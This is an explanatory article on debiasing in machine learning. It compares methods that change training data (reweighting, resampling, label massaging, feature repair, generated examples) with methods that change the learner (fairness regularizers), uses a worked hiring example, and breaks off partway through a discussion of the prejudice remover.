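# Changing the data or changing the learner: distributional and algorithmic debiasing in machine learning

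## Unfair models and the two places to intervene

Algorithmic fairness is the study of machine learning models that treat groups of people unequally, by sex, race, age or some other attribute. Such models help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a medical referral. A model can be accurate overall and still make far more mistakes about one group, or reject its members at a much higher rate. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) cites the well-known case of Amazon, which stopped developing a hiring system after gender bias was discovered in it.

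Attempts to repair such models are called debiasing, and most of them intervene in one of two places. Distributional methods change the data a model learns from, while algorithmic methods keep the data as it is and change how the model learns from it. Whether the two form one subject depends on what each does, which is easiest to see with a little notation and an example small enough to check by hand.

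### Ordinary training and the applicant table

A supervised model learns from examples with known answers. Each example has features X, a label Y that the model should predict, and a protected attribute A, which defines the groups used to compare the model's behaviour. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) uses the usual example of hiring, where X describes an applicant, Y records whether the applicant is a good fit for the job, and A is the applicant's gender.

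The ordinary way to train is empirical risk minimization. It picks the model parameters θ that make the average loss over the n training examples as small as possible:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(x_i, y_i; \theta)$$

The loss ℓ measures how far the model's prediction for one example is from its label. The formula has no separate term for A. Every example has the same weight, 1/n, so a small group contributes little to the sum however badly the model does on it.

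Now take an employer with records of 1,000 past applicants:

| | Hired (Y = 1) | Rejected (Y = 0) | Total | Hiring rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 (A = 0) | 360 | 240 | 600 | 60% |
| Group 1 (A = 1) | 80 | 320 | 400 | 20% |

A model that reproduces these labels exactly has a loss of zero, but it recommends 60% of group 0 and only 20% of group 1. Empirical risk minimization does not penalize this gap of 40 percentage points.

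### Four criteria

Whether the gap makes the model unfair depends on the fairness criterion. The table below gives the four criteria in common use, where Ŷ is the model's prediction, and applies them to two models. The "copying model" reproduces every label. The "blanket model" reproduces the labels of group 0 and rejects everyone in group 1.

| Criterion | Formula | Copying model | Blanket model |
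|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity: equal rates of positive predictions | $P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=0)=P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=1)$ | gap of 40 points | gap of 60 points |
| Equal opportunity: equal true positive rates | $P(\hat Y=1 \mid Y=1, A=0)=P(\hat Y=1 \mid Y=1, A=1)$ | no gap | gap of 100 points |
| Equalized odds: equal true positive and false positive rates | $P(\hat Y=1 \mid Y=y, A=0)=P(\hat Y=1 \mid Y=y, A=1)$ for y = 0 and y = 1 | no gap | gap of 100 points for y = 1, none for y = 0 |
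| Worst-group accuracy: accuracy where the model does worst | $\min_g P(\hat Y=Y \mid G=g)$ | 100% | 0% |

These criteria can conflict. The copying model satisfies equalized odds perfectly but fails demographic parity by 40 points. Whenever the groups differ in their share of positive labels, a model can meet both criteria only if its true positive rate equals its false positive rate, so its predictions carry no information about the label.

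*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed equalized odds and equal opportunity in response to flaws in demographic parity. Demographic parity rules out the perfect predictor whenever Y depends on A. It also lets an employer pick qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, provided the percentages match, and a model with very little training data on the second group may do this without anyone intending it. But demographic parity doesn't use Y, which is an advantage where the labels are suspect, because a model that copies a prejudiced employer's decisions will satisfy a criterion that treats Y as the truth.

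In the last row of the table, G can be the protected attribute alone or a combination of attribute and label, and this choice affects the measured accuracy. The blanket model makes 80 mistakes in 1,000, so its overall accuracy is 92%. Its accuracy is 80% in group 1 as a whole but zero among the hired members of that group.

Real models show the same pattern. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained an ordinary image network to tell blond from dark hair in celebrity photographs (the CelebA dataset). Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs showed blond men. On new photographs, the network was 94.8% accurate overall but only 41.1% accurate in the worst of the four combinations of hair colour and sex. It had scored at least 99.9% in every combination on the training photographs, so the gap appeared only on new ones.

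### Four causes

A remedy for one cause of unfairness may do nothing about another. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models, using 20 algorithms on 12 datasets, and found that the algorithms improved results under some kinds of imbalance but not others. Debiasing requires distinguishing four causes of unfairness.

The most familiar explanation is that the training data contain too few examples of a group, but there is less evidence than commonly assumed that this does much harm by itself. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect by deleting members of the disadvantaged group from training sets and leaving the test sets unchanged. On Adult, a dataset for predicting who earns more than $50,000, the true positive rates of men and women differed by 0.08 with all the women in the training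 set, by 0.09 with four fifths of them removed, and by 0.21 with none left. On a dataset for predicting employment, the gap between ethnic groups stayed at 0.05 throughout. Those results came from simple models on tabular data. With a neural network on chest X-rays, the gap between the sexes rose from 0.01 to 0.06, and a network that memorizes its training set, as Sagawa and colleagues' did, may well depend more on how many examples it has of each group.

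A correlation between group and label is something else, though one dataset often has both. Yang and colleagues split the input into the features that matter for the task, x_core, and an attribute a, and then use Bayes' theorem to factor the prediction:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{core} \mid y)}{P(x_{core})}\cdot\frac{P(a \mid y, x_{core})}{P(a \mid x_{core})}\cdot P(y)$$

The middle factor is the contribution of the attribute. In the applicant table, ignoring all other features, group 1 makes up 18% of the people hired (80 of 440) and 40% of the applicants, so the factor is 0.45. Multiplying the overall hiring rate of 44% by 0.45 gives group 1's rate of 20%. A model with access to A thus gains accuracy by scoring group 1 lower. More data of the same sort would not help. If group 1 had 160 people hired and 640 rejected, it would outnumber group 0, but its hiring rate would still be 20%. Yang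 and colleagues use "spurious" only for a correlation that is present in training and absent in use. The correlation in hiring may well persist in use, and then an ordinary accuracy test rewards the model for exploiting it.

Third, the labels may be wrong in one direction. The employer's records show who got the job, not who was fit for it. If 60% of group 1, or 240 people, were also fit and the employer wrongly rejected 160 of them, the table would be identical.

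Ceccon and colleagues imitated this by switching positive labels to negative in the disadvantaged group. On Adult, switching a fifth of them raised the gap between men and women from 0.08 to 0.21, as much as deleting every woman from the training set had. On the chest X-rays, switching a fifth raised the gap from 0.01 to 0.09, and switching all of them raised it to 0.48. They also suggest that even when labels are only mildly biased, it can be better to leave the disadvantaged group out of training. Six of their eight comparisons favor leaving the group out, but in five of those six the difference is smaller than its standard deviation, so the evidence for this is weak.

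Biased labels also make measurements of unfairness unreliable. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports on models that outline objects in images, trained on outlines deliberately corrupted for one group. As the corruption on the CelebA photographs rose from 50% to 75%, the gap between groups shrank from 11.4% to 10.0% when measured against the corrupted outlines, but grew from 5.5% to 17.0% when measured against the clean ones. Anyone tuning a debiasing method against the corrupted outlines would have concluded that unfairness was falling.

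The last cause is the proxy, a feature that stands in for the protected attribute without being labelled as such. Parraga, More and colleagues (2022), in *Debiasing Methods for Fairer Neural Models in Vision and Language Research*, give the example of a zip code that reveals ethnicity. Because of proxies, deleting column A from the data achieves little. Hardt and colleagues make the same point, using the term "redundant encodings".

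Ceccon and colleagues measured the strength of proxies by training a second classifier to predict A from X and scoring it on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifier scored 0.93 for sex on Adult and above 0.99 for sex on the chest X-rays, the same datasets on which wrong labels had done the most harm. On Compas, a dataset about reoffending, it scored only 0.69 for ethnicity, and even switching every positive label in the disadvantaged group did not significantly change the gap. This is probably because a model that can barely tell the groups apart cannot confine the damage to one of them. The other group's true positive rate falls too, so the gap stays about the same while the model gets worse for both groups. Proxies therefore do harm mainly by carrying the effect of biased labels or a correlation into the predictions.

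### The two kinds of method, and post-processing

*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) writes training as h = T(D), where a procedure T takes a distribution of examples D and returns a model h. One can then alter D, T, or the outputs of h.

A *distributional method* alters D. It is a fairness method that changes which examples the model learns from, what they contain or how often they count, before ordinary training begins. On the applicant table, one could count each of the 80 hired members of group 1 six times. They then weigh as much as 480 people, against 320 rejected, and the hiring rate of group 1 becomes 60%, the same as in group 0. Giving some examples more weight in the loss than others is *reweighting*. Using weights or resampling to make label and protected attribute statistically independent, as here, is *joint balancing*. Empirical risk minimization then runs as usual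 on the weighted data. (Equal rates in the data do not guarantee equal rates in the predictions.)

An *algorithmic method* alters T. It leaves the data as they are and changes the loss, the constraints, the optimization or the architecture. A simple one is the *fairness regularizer*, a penalty that grows with the disparity between groups:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(x_i, y_i; \theta) + \lambda\,\bigl|P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=0) - P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=1)\bigr|$$

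Let ℓ count mistakes. The copying model makes none, but its gap adds a penalty of 0.4λ. A model that also recommends 160 of the rejected applicants in group 1 brings both groups to 60% and has no penalty, but it disagrees with 160 of the 1,000 labels, for a loss of 0.16. When λ exceeds 0.4, the second model has the lower total, even though no record in the table has changed.

*Post-processing* adjusts the outputs of a trained model, and it belongs to neither kind. The employer could keep the model's scores and lower the pass mark for group 1 until 240 of its members get through. Hardt and colleagues proposed their method this way so that nobody would have to change an existing training pipeline. Choosing the pass marks requires scores, labels and group membership for a sample of people, but applying them requires the group membership of every new applicant, which, as Defrance and colleagues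 point out, is often impossible to get.

Papers in the field usually call distributional methods pre-processing and algorithmic methods in-processing. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 341 publications, with 123 under pre-processing, 212 under in-processing and 56 under post-processing. The counts total 391, so some publications must appear under more than one heading.

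### The curve on which methods are compared

Most of these methods have an adjustable setting. The employer could count the 80 hired members of group 1 three times instead of six, which gives a rate of 43%, or pick a different λ, or move the pass mark by less. Each setting yields a model with its own accuracy and gap, and plotting accuracy against gap for all settings gives the accuracy-fairness trade-off curve. Sakata and Fukuchi define the best possible curve through dominance. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and strictly better on one. The models that no other model dominates form the Pareto frontier, and each point on it gives the highest accuracy possible with a gap of at most δ, for some limit δ.

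In the applicant table, recommending more people from group 1 closes the gap with the least loss of accuracy, because each changed decision moves that group's rate by 1/400, compared with 1/600 in group 0. The best accuracy at a gap of δ is therefore 0.84 + 0.4δ, which is 100% at the full gap of 0.4, 88% at a gap of 0.1, and 84% at full demographic parity. The loss depends on how far apart the groups' hiring rates were to begin with, and if they had been equal, parity would not have reduced accuracy. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* (2024) cites a result of Menon and Williamson that the size of the trade-off is proportional to the correlation between the protected attribute and the label.

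Wilms and Heitz (2026) prove in *Fairness vs Performance* that, for a wide class of fairness measures, the frontier consists of group-specific thresholds on the probability that Y = 1. Its position depends on the population, the decision maker's interests and the fairness measure, but not on how the model was produced. Distributional methods, algorithmic methods and post-processing therefore all share this limit. They can differ in how close they get to it, because the theorem takes the true probabilities as known and allows a separate rule for each group, whereas a real method has to estimate the probabilities from limited data and may not be allowed to use A.

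Thresholds are also more convenient to adjust than a regularizer, because they can be changed after training with almost no computation, while a regularizer requires training another model for every new point on the curve. Sakata and Fukuchi add that applying thresholds after training often loses more accuracy than using a method that promotes fairness during training.

A curve also applies to only one fairness measure. *FairRF* (2026) compared methods of all three types by how often they reached the frontier. Reweighting with logistic regression did best on demographic parity. A different method, applied to random forests, did best on a measure that averages the gaps in true and false positive rates. No method was clearly best on equal opportunity.

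Measured accuracy is also only as reliable as the labels used to calculate it. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) describes work by Wick and colleagues, who simulated fair labels for their test data and found that accuracy and fairness then rose together. The applicant table can show the same effect. Suppose again that the employer wrongly rejected 160 members of group 1. The copying model, which matches the records perfectly, is now right about 840 people in 1,000. A model that also recommends exactly those 160 is right about all 1,000. But the records do not distinguish them from the other 160 rejected members of group 1, who really were unfit. A method that picked its 160 extra candidates at random from the 320 would find 80 of the right people and 80 of the wrong ones. It would also be right about 84% of people, so parity would leave accuracy unchanged.

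## Methods that change the training data

The employer with the 1,000 records can make some of them count more than others, edit their labels or features, or add new ones.

### Making some examples count more

The simplest method is subsampling, which discards records until the data are balanced. The smallest cell of the applicant table contains the 80 hired members of group 1. Cutting the other three cells to 80 gives both groups a hiring rate of 50%, but it leaves only 320 of the 1,000 records and removes more than three quarters of the people hired from group 0.

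Oversampling repeats records instead. Bringing all four cells up to 360 records takes 440 extra copies, and each hired member of group 1 then appears four or five times. This neither loses nor adds information. Repeating records may barely affect a model that memorizes its training set, like Sagawa and colleagues' network, because a loss near zero stays near zero when multiplied by five. In *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022) describe a popular variant called SMOTE, which generates new records close to existing ones rather than exact copies.

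Reweighting changes the balance without deleting or copying anything. The standard formula comes from Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*. It follows from two requirements: in the weighted data, label and protected attribute should be independent, and the overall hiring rate and the relative sizes of the groups should stay as they were. The weighted share of each cell, w(y, a)P(y, a), must then equal P(y)P(a), which gives

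$$w(y,a)=\frac{P(Y=y)\,P(A=a)}{P(Y=y,\,A=a)}$$

The numerator is the share of the data a cell would have if hiring did not depend on group, and the denominator is the share it actually has. For the hired members of group 1, the numerator is 0.44 × 0.4 = 0.176 and the denominator is 0.08, so each gets a weight of 2.2.

| Cell | Share if independent | Actual share | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
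| Group 0, hired | 0.264 | 0.36 | 0.73 | 264 |
| Group 0, rejected | 0.336 | 0.24 | 1.4 | 336 |
| Group 1, hired | 0.176 | 0.08 | 2.2 | 176 |
| Group 1, rejected | 0.224 | 0.32 | 0.7 | 224 |

Both groups now have a hiring rate of 44% (264 of 600 and 176 of 400). For learning algorithms that can't use weights, Kamiran and Calders draw records at random until each cell reaches its weighted count. They also propose preferential sampling, which duplicates and removes borderline cases first, on the theory that discrimination is most likely to have determined their outcomes.

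It is less obvious how weights can help group 1 if the model has no access to A. Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, derive the effect exactly for the case where one adds positive examples to the disadvantaged group until its rate matches the other group's. In the applicant table, this means counting the 80 hired members of group 1 six times. Let ω(x) be group 1's share of the hired people who have features x. The odds of being hired, given x, are then multiplied by

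$$1+(\mathrm{OR}-1)\,\omega(x)$$

where OR is the ratio between the two groups' odds of being hired, here 1.5/0.25 = 6. Take an applicant with a 30% chance of being hired according to the original data. If half of the hired people with the same features come from group 1, the odds rise by a factor of 3.5 and the chance becomes 60%. If none of them do, it stays at 30%. The correction thus works through proxies: it favours people who resemble the hired members of group 1, whichever group they belong to. Ma and colleagues prove that it narrows the gap in true positive rates under certain conditions, the main one being that group 1 is overrepresented among the positive examples just below the model's cutoff.

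Kamiran and Calders trained a decision tree on the Adult income dataset, and its rates of positive predictions for men and women differed by 16.5 percentage points. Preferential sampling reduced the gap to 3.3 points, while accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%. Reweighting and random resampling also narrowed the gap, but with a somewhat worse trade-off between the gap and accuracy.

Reweighting addresses one of the four causes of unfairness, the correlation between group and label. It does not add information about a small group or correct any labels. If the employer wrongly rejected 160 members of group 1, those people are still in the data as rejections, each with a weight of 0.7. Reweighting also makes the model depend heavily on a few people, since 80 records now count as 176. The formula also divides by zero if a cell is empty.

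### Choosing what to balance

"Balanced data" can mean several things, and some kinds of balancing do not reduce the gap in hiring rates. Suppose the employer balances only the groups, giving everyone in group 0 a weight of 0.83 and everyone in group 1 a weight of 1.25. Each group now counts as 500 people, but the hiring rates are still 60% and 20%, because hired and rejected members of a group get the same weight. Balancing only the classes (hired and rejected), so that each class counts as 500 people, gives rates of 66% and 24%, a slightly larger gap than before.

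Balancing the groups can harm the smaller one. Ma and colleagues show that enlarging a group raises the predicted chance of a positive label only where its members are more likely to have that label than members of the other group with the same features. If the employer hired people from group 1 less often than similar people from group 0, giving group 1 more weight lowers the scores.

*Balancing out Bias* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2021) compares the possible targets and adds a new one, which balances the groups only among positive examples. The table applies these targets, and Kamiran and Calders's, to the applicants. Its third column gives the number of records left if the employer reaches each target by subsampling.

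| Target | Weighted hiring rates, groups 0 and 1 | Records left | Closest criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal groups | 60%, 20% | 800 | Worst-group accuracy, with groups defined by A alone |
| Equal groups among positive labels only | 48%, 41% | 720 | Equal opportunity |
| Equal groups within each label | 44%, 44% | 640 | Equalized odds |
| Independence, with original proportions (Kamiran and Calders) | 44%, 44% | about 455 | Demographic parity |
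| Four equal cells | 50%, 50% | 320 | Worst-group accuracy, with groups defined by A and Y |

The last three targets all make the label and the attribute independent, so they are forms of joint balancing. They differ in the total weight they give each group and each label.

The link to equal opportunity comes from the loss function. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the average loss on a group's positive examples is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Lowering this loss tends to raise the group's true positive rate. In ordinary training, the 360 people hired from group 0 dominate the loss on positive examples, whereas the target of Han and colleagues weights the two groups equally. Even with equal weights, a model can do much better on one group if that group is easier to predict. The table therefore lists the criterion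 that each target is meant to satisfy, but training on the target does not guarantee it.

Han and colleagues tested the targets on short biographies from the web, where the model has to guess which of 28 professions a person has. They measured the gap between women's and men's true positive rates, combined over all professions:

| Target | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 82.3% | 16.0 |
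| Equal groups | 82.3% | 15.6 |
| Equal groups within each profession | 79.4% | 9.7 |
| All cells equal | 74.7% | 7.4 |

As in the applicant table, balancing the groups alone does almost nothing. Making all cells equal gives the smallest gap but lowers accuracy by 7.6 points, probably because it gives the rarest profession as much weight as the most common one. Few employers or hospitals would want that weighting unless the rare classes mattered as much to them as the common ones.

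### Learning the weights

The formula uses only the counts in the table, so the weights are the same whatever model the employer trains. In *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) used a genetic algorithm to search for weights that suit a particular model. The algorithm starts with 20 random sets of weights, one weight for each combination of group and label, and trains a model with each set. It then recombines and mutates the sets that give the best combinations of accuracy and fairness, for 50 generations.

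On 11 datasets, Saini and colleagues compared these evolved weights with Kamiran and Calders's formula and with equal weights. They scored each method by the area that its accuracy-fairness curve covers. The formula did not do significantly better than equal weights. Evolved weights beat both on 10 of the 11 datasets when the measures were accuracy and demographic parity, but on only 2 when the fairness measure was based on false negative rates.

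This is weaker evidence against the formula than it seems. The formula gives one set of weights, so training with it 1,000 times under different random seeds produces similar models. Training with 1,000 different sets of weights produces models that spread out along the curve and so cover more area. The evolved weights do give an employer a choice of trade-offs, but finding them requires training the model many times.

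Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *IFFair*, go further and choose a weight for each individual example. Their tool is the influence function, which estimates, without retraining, how the model's loss on a group would change if one removed a particular training example z:

$$I_a(z)=\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{group }a}\nabla\ell_j^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_z$$

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on one example, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. If removing an example would help the disadvantaged group more than the advantaged one, the method can lower that example's weight, possibly to zero, before retraining the model. Across seven datasets and four fairness measures, one version cut the gap by more than half in 17 of 28 cases, and another did so in 19.

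Both approaches need trained models to choose the weights, which makes them less clearly distributional than a formula based on counts.

### Changing the labels

Kamiran and Calders call their method for editing labels "massaging". It turns some rejections in the disadvantaged group (group 1) into hires, and the same number of hires in the other group (group 0) into rejections. Each pair of changes raises group 1's hiring rate by 1/400 and lowers group 0's by 1/600, which narrows the gap by 1/240. Closing a gap of 0.4 therefore takes 0.4 × 240 = 96 pairs. Group 1 then has 176 people hired and group 0 has 264, the same as the weighted counts that reweighting produces.

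Massaging also selects which people to relabel. A model trained on the original records first ranks everyone by their chance of being hired. The method then promotes the 96 highest-ranked rejected members of group 1 and demotes the 96 lowest-ranked hired members of group 0. In Kamiran and Calders's experiments, massaging and preferential sampling, which both rank people in this way, gave the best trade-offs. The edits also had more effect on unstable learning algorithms, such as decision trees, whose predictions react strongly to small changes in the data. More stable algorithms kept more of their accuracy but also more of the gap.

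Massaging is the method aimed most directly at wrong labels. The textbook chapter *Pre-processing Algorithms* describes relabelling as an attempt to mitigate historical bias, but relabelling does not necessarily make the labels more accurate. Suppose again that the employer wrongly rejected 160 members of group 1 and judged everyone else correctly, and that the ranking is perfect. The 96 promotions then correct 96 wrong labels, but the 96 demotions create 96 new ones, because everyone hired from group 0 was fit for the job. The data still contain 160 errors, 64 in group 1 and 96 in group 0. If the original labels were all correct, massaging introduces 192 errors.

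The demotions keep the overall hiring rate at 44%. An employer who believed the bias ran in only one direction would do better to promote people and demote no one. A real ranking won't be perfect, because the model that produces it learned from the same biased decisions.

### Changing the features

Editing features is one way to deal with proxies. The crudest edit, deleting the column for A, leaves the proxies in place. When Kamiran and Calders deleted sex from Adult, the decision tree's gap went from 16.48 to 16.65 points. But on Dutch census data the same step cut the gap from 34.9 to 17.9, so the effect depends on how strong the remaining proxies are.

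The disparate impact remover keeps the columns and changes the values in them. According to Hort and colleagues, it brings the groups' distributions of a feature closer together while preserving the order of people within each group. Suppose the applicants took a test, and the 90th percentile is 80 points in group 0 and 60 points in group 1. Full repair gives both of these people 70 points. In general, a person in group a with value x gets

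$$x' = F_M^{-1}\bigl(F_a(x)\bigr)$$

where F_a turns a value into a rank within the group, and F_M⁻¹ turns the rank back into a value on a common scale halfway between the groups. Partial repair moves each value only some of the way, which gives the method an adjustable setting.

After full repair, a single feature no longer reveals the group, but a combination of features still can. For example, education and experience can each have the same distribution in both groups but together reveal the group, if experienced applicants tend to have more education in one group and less in the other. The method also removes group differences in test scores that reflect real differences in preparation for the job. The employer must also repair each new applicant's features before using the model, which requires knowing the applicant's group, as group-specific thresholds do.

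Calmon, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, treat editing the data as an optimization problem. They search for a randomized transformation of the records that controls discrimination, limits how much any individual record changes, and keeps the data useful for prediction. The limit on individual changes can, for instance, stop the transformation from turning a school dropout into a university graduate. The implementation in AIF360, a software toolkit for fairness methods, can transform the labels as well as the features, so the method can also target a correlation between group and label.

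Unlike the methods above, causal preprocessing takes into account why a feature differs between groups. It divides features into admissible ones, which may legitimately carry the protected attribute's influence, and inadmissible ones, which may not. *CausalPre* (Zheng, Jiang and Tan, 2025) gives the example of hiring for manual labour. Physical strength differs between men and women on average, but it matters for the work, so it is admissible. The aim is a dataset in which sex affects hiring only through strength.

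Earlier methods either needed a diagram of all the causal relationships, which is rarely available, or enforced only the required statistical independence. According to Zheng and colleagues, enforcing independence alone can produce absurd records, such as data where every woman is weak and every man is strong. *CausalPre* instead estimates what the data would look like if only the admissible influences existed. It builds this distribution from small sets of closely related features, then edits the records to match. It needs no causal diagram, but someone still has to decide which features are admissible. Its guarantee also assumes a model that closely reproduces the distribution of its training data.

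### Adding new examples

All of the methods so far rework records that are already in the data. Collecting more records is the natural remedy for a group with too few examples, but it closes the gap in hiring rates only if the employer also selects the new records by label. To bring group 1's hiring rate to 60%, the employer needs to add 400 hired members to the data. At the current hiring rate, finding them means going through the records of 2,000 more applicants and leaving out the 1,600 who were rejected.

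AIhub's *A principled approach for data bias mitigation* (2026) presents an algorithm that calculates how many records to add to or remove from each group while keeping the overall distribution of labels fixed. For Compas, a dataset on reoffending, an exact solution across combinations of sex and race requires more than 182,000 new records. An approximate solution requires about 11,600 and leaves almost no bias by the article's measure. Even 11,600 more records may not exist, and any that do may come from a different population.

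Counterfactual augmentation makes new examples from existing ones. Hort and colleagues describe a version that copies the whole dataset, swaps the protected attribute in every copy and adds the copies to the original. Applied to the applicants, it gives each group 1,000 people, of whom 440 were hired, so both hiring rates are 44%. But the swap changes only the column for A, so the copy of a woman's record is labelled "man" but still has her first name, hobbies and employment history. If the model doesn't use A as an input, the copies are duplicates and the method has no effect.

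The swap is therefore useful only if it also changes the proxies. In text, one can replace "he" with "she" throughout, but images require a generative model. In *Distributionally Generative Augmentation for Fair Facial Attribute Classification*, Zhang, He and colleagues edited photographs of faces to change the person's apparent sex but not the smile. They then trained a network to give differently edited versions of a photograph similar internal representations, which is an algorithmic step.

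Their training set contained 20,000 photographs, 90% of which showed either a smiling woman or an unsmiling man. Ordinary training gave an equalized odds gap of 25.3 points and a worst-group accuracy of 70.1%. Using the edited photographs changed these to 7.4 points and 81.9%, with no loss of overall accuracy and without any labels for sex. Resampling, which did use those labels, left a gap of about 20 points. Zhang and colleagues note that reweighting can change how much each kind of example counts but can't produce kinds that are missing from the data.

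Generating entire images goes beyond that limit, at least in principle. *Stable Diffusion*, a widely used image generator, can produce photographs of blond men on request. But in *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found that it often put waterbirds on water even when the prompt specified land, so the generated data repeated the correlation it was meant to break. Basu and colleagues therefore tuned the generator on real images from each group and discarded the quarter of its output that matched the group least well. They trained a classifier on equal numbers of generated images per group, then adjusted only its last layer on real data.

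On the original datasets, generated images gave results comparable to those of Group-DRO, an algorithmic method that minimizes the highest loss of any group. When 99.9% of the training images followed the correlation, generated images did much better. This is plausible, because weighting or a different training objective can do little when the data contains almost no blond men. The generator also had very few examples of blond men to learn from, so Basu and colleagues tuned it on blond women and relied on what it had learned about men from other data.

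The same difficulty is more serious in medicine, where generated images must be clinically accurate as well as plausible. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) stresses that generated X-rays can rebalance a dataset only if the generator works equally well for every group. *FairGen* (2026), a system for generating medical images, therefore checks how much image quality varies between groups and uses physicians' preferences to steer the generator towards clinically accurate images.

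A classifier may also learn to recognize generated images by their flaws. If most images of one group are generated, those flaws become a new proxy for the group. *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* (2026) warns that detectors of faked videos can overfit to one generator's artefacts, and that fairness gained from generated data may not carry over to real footage.

Ma and colleagues represent this risk in their theory as the distance between the generated examples in a cell and the real ones. As the dataset grows and this distance shrinks, the gap in true positive rates approaches the one that perfectly balanced real data would give. In the applicant table, filling every cell to 360 takes 440 generated records, and 280 of them belong to the cell with only 80 real people, so most of the new data would come from the generator that is likely to be the worst. In practice,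 Ma and colleagues therefore try different numbers of generated records in each cell rather than making the cells equal. They test the resulting models on real data only and pick the allocation with the smallest gap among those that keep accuracy above a set level.

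## Methods that change the training procedure or the architecture

The employer can also leave the 1,000 records alone and change how the model learns from them. One reason to do this is bias amplification, in which a model's predictions are more strongly associated with the protected attribute than the training labels are. *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer* (Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment by Calders and Verwer on the Adult income data. In the labels, the share of high earners was 19 percentage points higher among men than among women. A simple classifier trained on those labels widened the gap to 34 points, or to 28 points when it was not given each person's sex. Kamishima and colleagues attribute the amplification to the tendency of learning algorithms to discard rare patterns, and women with high incomes were rare in this dataset.

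In *Modeling Techniques for Machine Learning Fairness*, Wan, Zha and colleagues (2021) give bias amplification as a reason to use algorithmic methods, which they divide into explicit and implicit. Explicit methods add a fairness measure to the training objective. Implicit methods change the internal representation from which a network makes its predictions. An implicit method can remove information about the group and still fail a particular fairness criterion, so the employer has to check the result against that criterion.

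### Adding a penalty

In the applicant table, the cheapest way to narrow the gap δ between the groups' rates of positive predictions is to recommend rejected members of group 1, at a cost of 0.4 of error rate per unit of gap. A model flexible enough to reproduce every label therefore has an error rate of 0.4(0.4 − δ). A fairness regularizer adds λδ, so the quantity that training minimizes is

$$0.4\,(0.4-\delta)+\lambda\delta = 0.16+(\lambda-0.4)\,\delta$$

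This is linear in δ, so its minimum is at one end of the range. It falls at the full 40-point gap if λ is below 0.4 and at no gap if λ is above 0.4. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.39 changes no decisions, but raising it from 0.39 to 0.41 changes 160. An employer who would accept a 10-point gap can't get one by adjusting λ.

Squaring the gap solves this problem. The sum 0.4(0.4 − δ) + λδ² is smallest at δ = 0.2/λ, provided λ is at least 0.5, so λ = 1 gives a gap of 20 points and λ = 2 gives 10. But the gap never reaches zero, because a squared penalty becomes negligible as the gap gets small. A linear penalty also changes real models more gradually than it changes this one. Their predictions for many applicants are uncertain, and changing a borderline decision lowers expected accuracy only slightly, so those decisions change first.

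The penalty depends on the size of the gap, not on how the model closes it. Rejecting 240 of the people hired from group 0 would also bring both rates to 20%. Training avoids this only because it would cause 240 errors instead of 160, and it would cause more errors only because group 0 is larger. If the group with the low hiring rate had 600 members and the other had 400, the way to reach parity with the fewest errors would be to reject 160 people whom the employer had hired, and nobody in the disadvantaged group would benefit. Reaching equality by harming the better-off group is called levelling down.

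If the criterion is equal opportunity, the penalty for this model is zero at any value of λ, because a model that reproduces every label has no gap in true positive rates. This is a weakness in large neural networks.

### Penalties that a network can learn from

Training a neural network requires a penalty that changes smoothly with the parameters. A count of recommended applicants doesn't change smoothly, because a tiny change to the parameters usually alters no decision. Most regularizers therefore use predicted probabilities. The simplest penalizes the difference between the groups' average probabilities, as in *Balancing Fairness, Privacy, and Accuracy* (Ekanayake, Naghizade and Chan, 2026).

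Two groups can have the same average predicted probability but different rates of positive decisions. Suppose that half of group 0 have a predicted probability of 0.8 and half have 0.2, while a quarter of group 1 have 0.8 and three quarters have 0.4. Both averages are 0.5, so the penalty is zero. With a cutoff of 0.5, however, the model recommends 50% of group 0 and 25% of group 1. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that such penalties cannot avoid this mismatch between substitute and criterion, and that the mismatch also makes training less stable.

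The prejudice remover of Kamishima and colleagues penalizes mutual information, which measures how much the prediction reveals about the group:

$$R(\theta)=\sum_{i}\ \sum_{y\in\{0,1\}}P_\theta(y\mid x_i,a_i)\,\ln\frac{\hat P(y\mid a_i)}{\hat P(y)}$$

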